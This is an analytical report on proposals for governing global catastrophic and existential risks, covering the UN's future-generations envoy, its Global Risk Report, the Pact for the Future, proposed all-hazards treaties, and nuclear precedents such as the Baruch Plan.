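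It therefore seems plausible that the new framework will mention extreme or cascading hazards, but an explicit commitment on existential risk seems unlikely. Nuclear war and AI would be the hardest to include, since powerful states could refuse to discuss them in talks about disasters. Even so, one sentence asking UNDRR to assess hazards that could become global catastrophes would give it a basis for a small permanent team. Such a team would closely resemble the first stage of the 2017 proposal, with the same risk of false reassurance if it had no money.

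Governments are negotiating a separate, binding agreement on protecting people in disasters. A working group met in April 2026 to prepare a combined text from existing draft articles and governments' proposals, according to UNDRR. The draft articles deal largely with a state that has suffered a disaster and others that offer help. They would be much less useful in a catastrophe that damaged every country at once, because there might be nobody able to help.

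## UN plans for an envoy, risk reports and a council for future generations

In 2007 campaigners founded the World Future Council, one of several organisations that have pressed the UN to appoint someone to speak for people not yet born. Their best early chance came at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. A first draft of the outcome document committed governments to considering an ombudsman or high commissioner for future generations, but the final version only asked the Secretary-General for a report. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, delivered it in 2013. Its options included a high commissioner and a more modest special envoy, but governments took up neither.

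Ban's successor, António Guterres, revived the proposal for an envoy in *Our Common Agenda* (2021), the UN reform plan that Jerome Glenn urged the Millennium Project's supporters to back.

### What Guterres proposed in 2021

The plan ranges from vaccines to outer space. Five of its proposals concern future generations or extreme risks:

- a special envoy to represent people expected to be born over the coming century
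- a Futures Lab, to pool the UN's work on foresight, assess how major policies would affect the future and help governments do the same
- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body with nothing left to do
- a Declaration on Future Generations, setting out what the living owe to them.

Guterres also wanted an Emergency Platform, a standing plan for bringing leaders together in a global crisis.

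The passage that Glenn quoted calls for an effort to "better define and identify the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks that we face", but adds that the world cannot "wait for an agreement on definitions before we act". That was sensible, given how widely researchers' thresholds vary. But whoever writes a risk report would eventually have to decide what counts as a risk.

Guterres, the head of the UN, also argued that new preparations should be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", because nobody knows whether the next one will be a pandemic, a war, a cyberattack or a technology gone wrong. This is the main idea behind an all-hazards body.

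In the most ambitious part of the package, Guterres invited governments to turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum that would act for future generations and advise on shared resources and global risks. The Council is one of the UN's six principal organs and used to supervise territories on their way to independence. It suspended its work in 1994, when the last of them, Palau, became independent.

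The Trusteeship Council is an attractive choice because it already exists and has a high formal rank. However, formally changing its purpose would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, which two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify. Under the existing rules, those five, which were also the first countries to acquire nuclear weapons, are the Trusteeship Council's only remaining members. They would make up the whole council for future generations unless governments also changed the membership.

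### What governments accepted in 2024

At the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote, with the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex.

| Proposal | Result in September 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted | Review meeting due in 2028 |
| Special envoy | Weakened | No envoy and no funded post |
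| Futures Lab | Already running as a network, which Guterres had set up | Still running |
| Global risk report | Left to the Secretary-General | First edition published in 2025 |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Dropped | Still dormant |
| Defining extreme risks | Dropped, though the Pact acknowledges that catastrophic and existential risks are rising | No agreed definition |

The proposals that survived required very little of governments. A declaration costs nothing, and Guterres could run the lab and produce the risk report with existing staff and partners.

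The Declaration weakened the proposal for an envoy. In it, governments "take note" of the proposal, a phrase that the General Assembly decided in 2001 expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so they did not promise to appoint one. The envoy's role also became narrower. Guterres had wanted the envoy to represent the interests of people born over the next hundred years, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks the commitment, gives the envoy's purpose as supporting "the implementation of this Declaration".

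Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the countries behind a last-minute amendment, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024). They wanted to add language against intervention in matters of national sovereignty and to give talks between governments priority over the views of campaigners and companies. The Assembly decided not to act on the amendment. Because it was not aimed at the envoy or the Trusteeship Council, it is little evidence of who objected to them.

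Most of the bargaining had taken place earlier, in private. The Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) describes negotiators contesting every sentence of the Declaration for months. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reports that legal experts wanted stronger language on rights. The Declaration mostly refers to the "needs and interests" of future generations, which is weaker because a government can consider an interest and then ignore it, whereas a court can enforce a right.

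### The first Global Risk Report

The risk report bears more directly on extreme risks than any other part of the package. The first edition, the United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025), came out in July 2025, more than a year after the UN finished collecting the data.

The UN's risk report is an opinion survey. Between February and May 2024, the UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. Official representatives of 83 member states took part. The other respondents came mostly from campaign groups, universities, risk consultancies and companies, and some were UN staff. Respondents rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and on how severe the harm would be.

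The UN's analysts combined the two ratings into an "importance" score, apparently by multiplying them, which would make 49 the maximum. Each respondent also rated how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five randomly chosen risks. Because there were 28 risks, about 200 people at most rated the institutions on each one.

| Risk | Importance | Rank out of 28 | Preparedness (1–7) |
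|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Biological risks | 32.3 | 11 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 16 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 31.0 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 27.5 | 26 | 4.1 |
| Space-based events | 23.4 | 28 | 3.6 |

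The UN identified 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for. They include disinformation, a new pandemic, biological risks and AI. Climate inaction ranked first for importance but is not on the list, because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk.

Nuclear weapons are not on the list either. Weapons of mass destruction scored a tenth of a point higher than AI for both importance and preparedness, which was evidently enough to keep them off. A government that based its priorities on the 11 vulnerabilities would leave out nuclear war because of differences too small to mean much.

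If the analysts did multiply likelihood by severity, the scoring also works against unlikely disasters. An extinction-level event rated 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity would score 14, while a familiar problem rated 6 and 5 would score 30. And the severity scale stops at "extremely severe impact", so respondents could not rate human extinction as worse than a disaster that killed a tenth of the population.

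Some of the survey's categories are too broad to be useful. "Space-based events" combines asteroid impacts with solar storms that damage satellites, and "natural hazard risks" combines volcanoes with bad weather. Readers therefore can't tell from the low score for space how respondents saw asteroids. The UN had no official definition even of a "global risk", so the survey used a loose one: an event or condition that would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet.

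The sample is also skewed by region. About a quarter of humanity lives in Central and Southern Asia, but only 7% of respondents came from there, while 46% came from Europe and North America.

The survey is still useful as a record of what people who deal with the UN worry about. The barriers to managing the risks that they chose most often were weak governance or coordination (1,568 mentions) and a lack of political consensus (1,388), compared with 640 mentions for inadequate funding. They also rated institutions better at spotting risks (4.7 out of 7, on average) than at reducing or mitigating them (4.1 for each), which suggests that they think other measures are needed more than another report.

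Guterres promised a second edition by December 2026, much sooner than under the five-year cycle originally planned. The first new team he announced in response to the findings was to work on disinformation.

### The envoy who was never appointed

The appointment of an envoy looked certain for a few months after the summit. In October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". The World Federalist Movement celebrated the news in *One big step closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*. By March 2025 the timing had slipped to "later this year", according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025).

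*Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the General Assembly's budget committee refused to fund the envoy post, and that the proposed budget for 2026 left it out. UN officials had nevertheless finished the terms of reference by the end of July. Daniella Tilbury is a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar and is sympathetic to the idea of an envoy.

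The UN's tracker now lists the envoy's appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no envoy and therefore no staff. The next Secretary-General will decide whether to revive or drop the plan.

The committee had already cut the funding request for the rest of the Pact. Guterres asked for $8.5 million to start carrying it out in 2025, and governments approved $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD. The approved amount was less than 0.1% of the UN's $3.7 billion regular budget for the year. The UN was short of money, but sums this small suggest that many governments did not care much about the envoy either.

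SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, a letter from campaigners, lists three tasks that the draft terms of reference would have given the envoy: helping governments apply the Declaration, linking it to other international negotiations, and getting the UN's own agencies to act on it. None of the three mentions extreme risks, and the envoy could not have blocked a decision or demanded information from a government.

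The campaigners suggested that philanthropists could pay for the envoy. This would remove the budget committee's main excuse, and Secretaries-General have often appointed envoys on their own authority. But governments might reasonably dislike a UN official paid by private donors, especially donors with strong views about which risks matter.

Some less visible arrangements do exist. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a group of governments that want it carried out. Guterres's office was also asked to set up a network of staff across the UN responsible for future generations, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. Tilbury thinks this kind of routine work may prove as important as an envoy. That is possible, but officials given this responsibility on top of another job can easily make it their lowest priority.

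The European Union has moved faster than the UN. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations, with a named commissioner in charge and a progress report due in early 2028. Its main subjects include education, jobs, housing and healthcare, so it will mostly benefit young people who are already alive. A UN envoy could easily end up focusing on young people too, because they can lobby for attention, unlike people not yet born.

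### Would an envoy make a difference?

In October 2025 the United Nations University published the fullest recent case for the post, Adam Day's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. Day heads the Geneva office of the university's policy research centre. UN80 is Guterres's programme to make the UN cheaper and simpler.

Day thinks an envoy could give these reforms a purpose beyond saving money, by asking what kind of organisation would best handle the largest risks facing future generations. The envoy could also help governments choose between the UN's thousands of mandates. For example, cutting disaster relief saves money today but may cost far more later. The envoy could take guidance from the United Nations' *Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023), eight principles that the heads of UN agencies have endorsed. Day also expects an envoy to speak up for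 small countries and young people, who have had little say in the reforms.

The second argument would matter most if it were right, but it is the least convincing. Choosing between mandates is largely a dispute over the budget, and Day concedes that an envoy could not directly influence the budget or force governments to be more ambitious. The envoy would have to persuade them instead, and these governments had just refused to pay for the post.

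In *No second to spare* (2025), Manpreet Sethi, who writes on nuclear policy, proposes a series of "existential risk reduction summits" that the envoy might convene, a role more closely tied to extreme risks. Leaders would work through simulated crises and see where their decisions led, as they did at the Nuclear Security Summits of the 2010s.

This is a better fit for an official with no formal powers. However, leaders went to the first of those earlier summits because the US president invited them, and Russia stayed away from the last one, in 2016. An envoy would struggle to get leaders to attend if their governments had declined to fund the post.

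There is little evidence from national experience to help settle the question. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, Day (2024) credits national envoys in places like Wales and New Zealand with "real success", but the footnote cites the Welsh commissioner's own website, which is not an independent source.

Wales has the best-known example of a public office for future generations. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and it created a commissioner who advises them and reviews their work but cannot overturn their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. It is unclear how much the commissioner's opposition influenced the decision, because the first minister also cited the cost.

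Similar national bodies have been closed or downgraded. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and did not renew it after its first term. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but in 2012 reduced the role to a deputy's post in a general ombudsman's office.

Even if the Welsh commissioner has been a success, a UN envoy would lack what probably matters most, a law that public bodies have to follow. The Welsh office also deals mainly with transport, health, housing and similar subjects, so its record offers very little evidence about pandemics or nuclear war. An envoy might be worth a modest salary for the chance of a few useful meetings, but it is much harder to argue that one would noticeably lower the risk of extinction.

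### Day's plan to "human-proof" the UN

Day had doubts about the whole package before governments cut it down. In the February 2024 paper for the coming summit, Day called a new role for the Trusteeship Council unlikely because governments were finding even the Emergency Platform contentious. Day also worried that envoys and expert panels too closely resembled earlier UN efforts.

The trouble, in Day's view, starts with how people think, and five habits make large future risks easy to neglect:

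- People favour the present over the future, and elections reinforce this.
- They judge risks by their own experience, which includes no nuclear war and no extinction.
- They cannot feel a thousand times more concern about a harm that is a thousand times greater.
- They wait for a scientific consensus that can take decades, as it did with smoking and climate change.
- They rush from one crisis to the next.

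Day wanted to design institutions around these habits, much as some hotels make guests put their key card in a slot so that the lights go off when they leave.

The most practical suggestion is a "gap report" on global catastrophic risk. The UN Environment Programme already publishes one on emissions, which compares governments' pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris temperature goals. A similar report on catastrophic risks would show how far preparations fall short. It would be more useful than the Global Risk Report's opinion scores, but it needs targets to measure against, and few exist outside climate policy. In 2021, G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, but no comparable target exists for feeding people after a super-eruption.

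Day also proposed that governments commit a fixed share of spending to research and planning for the future, like the target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Most donor countries miss the aid target, so the precedent is not encouraging, but campaigners can still cite a target when governments miss it.

Another proposal was for every government to appoint a non-political envoy for future generations and to adopt some long-term plans that elections could not alter. Protecting plans from elections would guard against short-term thinking, but it would also stop later voters, who are among the people the plans are supposed to help, from correcting mistakes.

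Day's fourth idea was for the summit to set out rights for future generations, which might spread through national laws as human rights did after 1948. Governments preferred the phrase "needs and interests" in the Declaration, which shows how far they were from agreeing to that.

The last proposal was to "leapfrog" gradual reform. Day's two examples, which the proposal labelled as stretches, were an international research centre for protecting humanity, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, and a more serious look at thorium as a nuclear fuel. The research centre could be valuable for hazards that few scientists study, such as super-eruptions, but it would cost far more than the envoy that governments had refused to fund.

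## Proposed treaties and agencies to prevent catastrophe from any cause

A UN envoy could have asked governments to prepare for disaster, but requiring them to do so normally takes a treaty. Proposals for treaties and agencies against extreme risks go back at least to 2004, when Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have opened negotiations on any proposal that covers many hazards.

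### Posner's agencies

Posner was concerned with disasters that could end advanced civilisation or kill everyone. According to *The Big One*, a review of the book by Parson (2007), Posner concentrated on four: asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism, and a particle accelerator accident that turns the Earth into a small ball of "strange matter". He set aside natural pandemics and volcanoes as too small, and superintelligent machines as decades away.

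According to Quirk (2006), Posner's book proposed an international environmental protection agency, an agency for biological weapons, a centre for assessing and responding to catastrophes, a court for scientific questions, and a review of catastrophic risks before new projects go ahead. The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank opposed to the whole plan, adds that Posner wanted a heavy tax on emissions, more money for NASA to deal with asteroids, and a US federal agency to judge risky experiments. He would therefore have left asteroids and physics experiments largely to the United States. For bioterrorism, he was also open to limiting what foreign students could study and to torturing suspects, according to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005).

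Quirk called these suggestions "scattergun", which seems fair, but they did share a method. Posner wanted governments to compare the annual cost of protection with the average annual loss they can expect. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) applied this to tsunamis. Warning systems and better emergency services would probably cost less than the average losses. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

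The method is much less reliable when nobody knows the probability. Before an accelerator opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, in 2000, one team of physicists put the risk of a strange-matter disaster at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, and another at no more than 1 in 500,000. With about 6.5 billion people alive when Parson wrote, those upper limits equal 13 and 13,000 expected deaths a year. Parson gives 1,000 to 10,000 a year for asteroids. An agency using Posner's test could rank accelerators far below asteroids or slightly above them, depending on which limit it chose. Most experts thought the true risk was extremely small.

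Parson agreed that all four risks deserved more attention, but found that Posner had applied the cost-benefit framework thinly and unevenly and had relied on separate arguments for each risk.

### Wilson's treaty on emerging technologies

The most detailed plan for a binding treaty is in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, a 2013 law journal article by Grant Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Wilson wanted a single treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, because the technologies increasingly overlap and a broad treaty could cover new ones without fresh negotiations. Every state would need to join, because developers could otherwise move to one that hadn't. For example, Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to clone a human, threatened to work in Mexico or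 Japan if the United States banned human cloning.

The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Wilson wanted a version that obliges governments to act. Many treaties contain a weaker form. Under the UN climate convention, for example, governments should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone action, but they are not obliged to act.

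Under Wilson's proposal, a body of experts would review the evidence on a technology such as swarms of microscopic robots sent underground to look for oil, one of his examples. If the experts found "reasonable grounds for concern", a test Wilson borrowed from the European Commission, every member state would have to regulate the robots or ban them until there was more research. The developer could then try to rebut the finding, and would bear the burden of proof.

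If even a great deal of research does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, the experts would require precautions against the worst plausible outcome, as long as these were fairly cheap. Wilson suggests a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. A stricter option would ban making certain lethal viruses until researchers had shown that a vaccine worked.

The experts would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public. With powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency, they could require permits, set safety rules for laboratories and ban products. The most dangerous laboratories would have to register, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to international inspectors. Machines that make DNA would need licences and electronic locators. Laboratories that broke the rules would pay fines, and governments that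 failed to regulate them would pay for serious damage.

Wilson also wanted citizens to be able to bring cases to a court, either one in each country or an international one. American judges generally ask whether expert evidence is testable and widely accepted, and a claim about a catastrophe that has never happened will usually fail both tests. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, struggled to get a court to consider their case. The judges on Wilson's proposed court would have scientific training and would have to consider minority opinions.

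The treaty would also cover scientific publishing. In 2011, researchers engineered a bird flu virus that spread easily among ferrets. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the method but had no power to enforce its recommendation. Under the treaty, an international body could require researchers to remove the dangerous details before publishing their work.

The voting rules may be the boldest part of the plan. The experts could draft a change to the treaty, such as adding a new technology, and a majority or two-thirds vote would make it binding on every member, including those that voted no. Wilson took this idea from the ozone treaty, whose members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote. But agreeing to obey future rules on technologies nobody has invented is a much bigger risk for a government than accepting stricter limits on a known chemical. Members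 could overrule the experts, also by a majority or two-thirds vote. If all 193 UN members joined and chose two-thirds, 65 governments could keep a ban in force even if the other 128 wanted to lift it.

The inspection system suits laboratories better than software, because inspectors can seal a freezer full of viruses but cannot easily tell how many copies of an AI model exist. Wilson's view that bioengineering was the only immediate threat, and AI a later one, now looks dated.

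Wilson presents all this as the framework of a model treaty but does not draft its articles. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another law journal article, argues instead that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI.

In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) considered where states might negotiate such a treaty. The UN General Assembly was the most common venue, but only governments and certain UN bodies can put items on its agenda. The WHO had produced only one treaty, on tobacco, and AI was outside its remit. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, preferred non-binding texts. Wilson and Baum leaned towards a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later, but warned that governments had "treaty fatigue". According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they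 also ran a crowdfunding campaign for such treaties. No negotiations seem to have followed.

### Ord's case for existential security

Toby Ord's two-page essay in *A new uncertainty complex* (2022), the opening chapter of UNDP's *Human Development Report 2021/2022*, begins with how long humanity might last. It describes "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Ord argues that humanity must first reduce immediate threats, such as nuclear war, and then create lasting protections comparable to fire brigades and safety codes.

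Ord illustrates the argument with a graph of humanity's chance of survival, which can fall but never recover. If the risk of extinction in any one year is *r*, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − *r*. To last *n* years, humanity has to survive every one of them, so the chance is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
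| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Politicians would hardly worry about a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, but at that rate humanity would more likely than not die out within 1,000 years. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. To have an even chance of surviving another 300,000, humanity would need an average yearly risk of about 1 in 430,000.

Any constant risk of extinction, however small, makes extinction almost certain eventually. But if the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. An institution that held the risk steady could therefore delay extinction, but it would have to keep reducing the risk to protect humanity over very long periods.

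Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and this uncertainty makes the outlook less bleak than the table suggests. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or practically zero, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 68%. The formula shows that a lasting reduction in risk would be very valuable, but not that an international institution would reduce the risk.

Ord thinks much of the answer must come from international institutions, and says that one aimed at existential security would need four things:

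- **Foresight.** It would have to spot risks early enough to avoid them or prepare, using the best available methods for making accurate probability forecasts.
- **Trust.** Both the public and the elites of many countries would have to believe it. Ord suggests learning from the IPCC's openness and its attempts at neutrality.
- **Coordinating ability.** Every country benefits from avoiding extinction, but the costs of doing so fall unevenly, so the institution would have to find a plan that all of them could accept.
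- **Lasting buy-in.** Governments would have to give up some sovereignty and remain committed for generations.

The IPCC's way of winning governments' trust is slow, which partly conflicts with good forecasting, since forecasters have to change their estimates as soon as the evidence changes. Ord doesn't say which should take priority.

Ord concedes that the support doesn't exist yet, but thinks a new crisis could make such an institution move quickly "from unthinkable to inevitable", much as the Second World War led to the UN. This is plausible but uncomfortable to depend on, since an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. The crisis would have to frighten governments without stopping them from functioning.

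To show that the commitment could last, Ord compares the task to writing a constitution, which binds later generations to certain rules but lets them change those rules when circumstances change. A few constitutions have lasted for centuries, so it can be done. But many others have failed within decades, and those that last usually have courts and police to enforce them. Most treaties also let governments withdraw, which constitutions do not normally allow provinces to do. Even a commitment that held for 300 years would have lasted only a thousandth as long as humans have existed so far.

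Ord's essay describes what an institution would have to do. It leaves the design to others and gives no rules on membership, voting or inspections.

### How a tail risk treaty would work

Rhodes and Kemp suggested tail risk treaties, mainly for environmental dangers, that would impose very few obligations until a warning came. They only sketched the idea.

The Atlantic Ocean has a circulation that carries warm water north and keeps western Europe mild. Climate change could weaken it sharply or shut it down. A treaty to deal with this might have four steps:

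1. Governments choose a warning signal, such as the strength of the current averaged over several years, and pay for the instruments that measure it.
2. They agree on a threshold, at a level where scientists think there is still time to act.
3. Each government commits in advance to specific measures, such as closing coal plants early or paying into a food reserve.
4. An independent body announces when the signal has passed the threshold, and the commitments take effect without another round of talks.

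The attraction of agreeing in advance is that governments bargain while the danger still seems remote and nobody knows exactly who will suffer most. They may also promise more if they think they will probably never have to keep the promise. But a government that didn't expect to keep its promise may refuse when it has to.

Preparing the response matters as much as detecting the danger. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* describes early warning as "inert without an action space", meaning a set of tested measures ready for use. Its example is the Arctic, which is warming more than four times as fast as the global average and where nobody has a standing mandate or funding for early action. The Global Tipping Points report recommended both early warning and rapid response to leaders at COP30, the 2025 UN climate summit.

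### Proving that the threshold has been crossed

A government that wanted to avoid paying would probably dispute the evidence. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, explains that this would often be easy because the conditions that drive a tipping point may change only slightly before the whole system shifts. It may be too late to save the Atlantic circulation by the time everyone accepts that it is collapsing.

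The treaty would therefore need a threshold that comes well before the tipping point and is easy to measure. Instruments can measure whether the current has averaged less than a certain flow for five years, but not whether it is about to collapse. If governments set the threshold too cautiously, however, they could spend billions on a false alarm and ignore the next one, and if they set it too loosely, the warning would come too late.

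Uncertainty also weakens the reason to cooperate. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) uses economic models to show that treaties can easily coordinate countries when they know exactly where the catastrophic threshold lies and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Cooperation typically collapses when the location of the threshold is uncertain, but not when the only uncertainty is how bad the catastrophe would be.

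Suppose ten countries must cut emissions by 100 units in total to avoid disaster, and nine have cut 10 units each. If the tenth refuses, disaster is certain, so it has a strong reason to cut. But suppose the required total could be anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. The tenth country's cut then lowers the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. Unless disaster would harm that country more than ten times as much as making the cut would, it is better off refusing.

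A good warning system could help by narrowing the estimated range of the required total. If scientists could place that total between 95 and 105, the countries could aim for 105, and the outcome would again depend on each country's share. Barrett's result is a reason to spend heavily on measurement before negotiating commitments.

Coral reefs have already passed their tipping point and may stop functioning within a decade, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025). When scientists announced this, no treaty required governments to do more in response to the warning.

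The idea might work better for the food shortages that could follow a nuclear war, a super-eruption or a large asteroid impact. Governments could agree now to keep exporting food and share their reserves if the forecast for the world's grain harvest fell by, say, a fifth. That threshold would be easier to check than a tipping point, and the agreement would apply whatever caused the harvests to fail. Governments would find it hard to keep the promise when their own voters were hungry.

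### One convention with many protocols

States could also cover many hazards through a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general aims and creates shared institutions but imposes few detailed duties. They would then add protocols, each a separate agreement with binding rules on one subject. A state that joined the convention could choose which protocols to join.

A convention on extreme risks might define a global catastrophe, set up a secretariat and a scientific committee, and require each member to report on its preparations. One protocol could deal with dangerous pathogens, another with solar geoengineering, and a third with food supply after a loss of sunlight. If researchers discovered a new hazard, governments could add a protocol without renegotiating the rest.

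The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works roughly as a framework to which members add protocols, such as one on blinding lasers. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed it, great powers had shown little interest in a protocol on autonomous weapons, and the convention had no means of enforcing its decisions. A framework makes it easier to start talks, but it cannot make a powerful state sign the most important protocol. Wilson's proposal for majority voting would solve that problem for states already in the treaty, but many states would probably stay out because of it.

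### The drafts that exist

No one appears to have drafted a complete treaty covering every kind of extreme risk. The closest effort is the Council for the Human Future's campaign for the UN to adopt an Earth System Treaty. Cribb (2023), in *We need an Earth System Treaty to save civilisation*, says it would address ten human-made threats, including nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, dangerous technologies and misinformation. The ten do not include asteroids or volcanoes.

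Cribb lists 14 items that the treaty should contain but does not draft any articles. The items include a ban on nuclear weapons, a plan to reduce the human population voluntarily, a World Truth Commission to expose disinformation, a global currency and all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Many governments would object to at least one of these, and putting them in a single treaty would give those governments a reason to reject the rest, including a pandemic plan, which is already hard to agree on.

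Individuals and companies could also sign the treaty, which Cribb considers its most radical feature. Their signatures might put pressure on politicians but would not bind any state. Cribb says only one country is needed to propose the treaty at the UN, but none seems to have done so. The Council for the Human Future's petition *Save a Habitable Earth for our Children* still describes the treaty as a proposal.

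Lawyers have written fuller texts on the environment alone. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and campaign groups, helped produce the *Draft International Covenant on Environment and Development* (2015), now in its fifth edition. UN members received the fourth edition in 2010 but have not adopted the covenant. Turner's *Draft Framework Treaty for Global Environmental Governance* would require businesses and individuals, as well as states, to protect the environment. Roderick's *Draft Declaration on Planetary Boundaries* (2011) is about scientific limits on environmental damage. A declaration would be easier to adopt than a treaty but would not normally bind anyone.

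The Global Governance Forum goes further by promoting a draft Second UN Charter, released in 2024. Under it, an Earth System Council would oversee environmental treaties and eventually merge them, the UN Environment Programme would become a stronger agency, and a single science panel would cover climate, biodiversity, chemicals and waste. These drafts show that lawyers can write a treaty on many linked problems, but none would create a system to control engineered viruses or AI.

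### Who joins, who checks and who decides

The main all-hazards and multi-hazard proposals differ most in how much of the machinery they specify.

| | Wilson | Ord | Tail risk treaty | Earth System Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | All states | Many states, with strong public support | States that commit in advance | All states; individuals and companies may also sign |
| Trigger | Experts find "reasonable grounds for concern" | Forecasts, with no set trigger | A warning signal passes an agreed threshold | Scientific limits on environmental damage |
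| Verification | Registration, reports and inspection of records | Not specified | Monitoring of the hazard; no checks on states specified | Not specified |
| Enforcement | Fines, liability and a court | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Voting | Majority or two-thirds | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Wilson's plan is the only one of the four detailed enough for a government to begin negotiating from, but that detail also makes it the easiest to attack. A tail risk treaty would need two kinds of checking, although it looks simpler than Wilson's plan. Satellites and buoys can measure ice and ocean currents without any government's cooperation, but finding out whether a state has filled its food reserve or closed its coal plants could require inspectors on the ground.

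Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, argues that proposals for global governance overstate the benefits of collaboration and understate its drawbacks. In Lerner's view, nation-states respond better to existential threats because they have clearer political accountability. This is a good argument for leaving disaster relief and most stockpiles to national governments. It is weaker for engineered viruses, because voters cannot punish a foreign government for a careless laboratory.

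## Nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties as precedents

An American proposal of 1946 already contained much of what Wilson wanted in a treaty on emerging technologies, including inspectors, penalties and decisions that no single country could block. It failed, but governments later accepted weaker controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons. They also agreed to an ozone treaty that has nearly eliminated the chemicals it covers.

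### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed handing the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international authority. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had dropped two on Japan ten months earlier.

Most of the plan came from a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished in March. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the committee's consultants. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants thought inspections alone would never be enough. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own all the mines, refineries and plants that produced bomb material, leaving states with research and civilian power stations.

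Ownership would make cheating easier to spot. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so an inspector at a national plant has to work out what its operators intend. If the Authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any other plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal", as Baruch said in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). In case the system collapsed, the consultants would have spread the Authority's plants across several countries so that no state could seize them all.

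Baruch kept the Authority but made the plan tougher on violators and more favorable to private business. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | Owned by the Authority | Left largely to industry, with licences and inspections | No international ownership |
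| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the Authority exists | Disposed of once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Little emphasis on it | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The two governments disagreed most sharply about who should make concessions first. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium supplies, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal secret information while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway and lost very little. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm almost at once, before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb.

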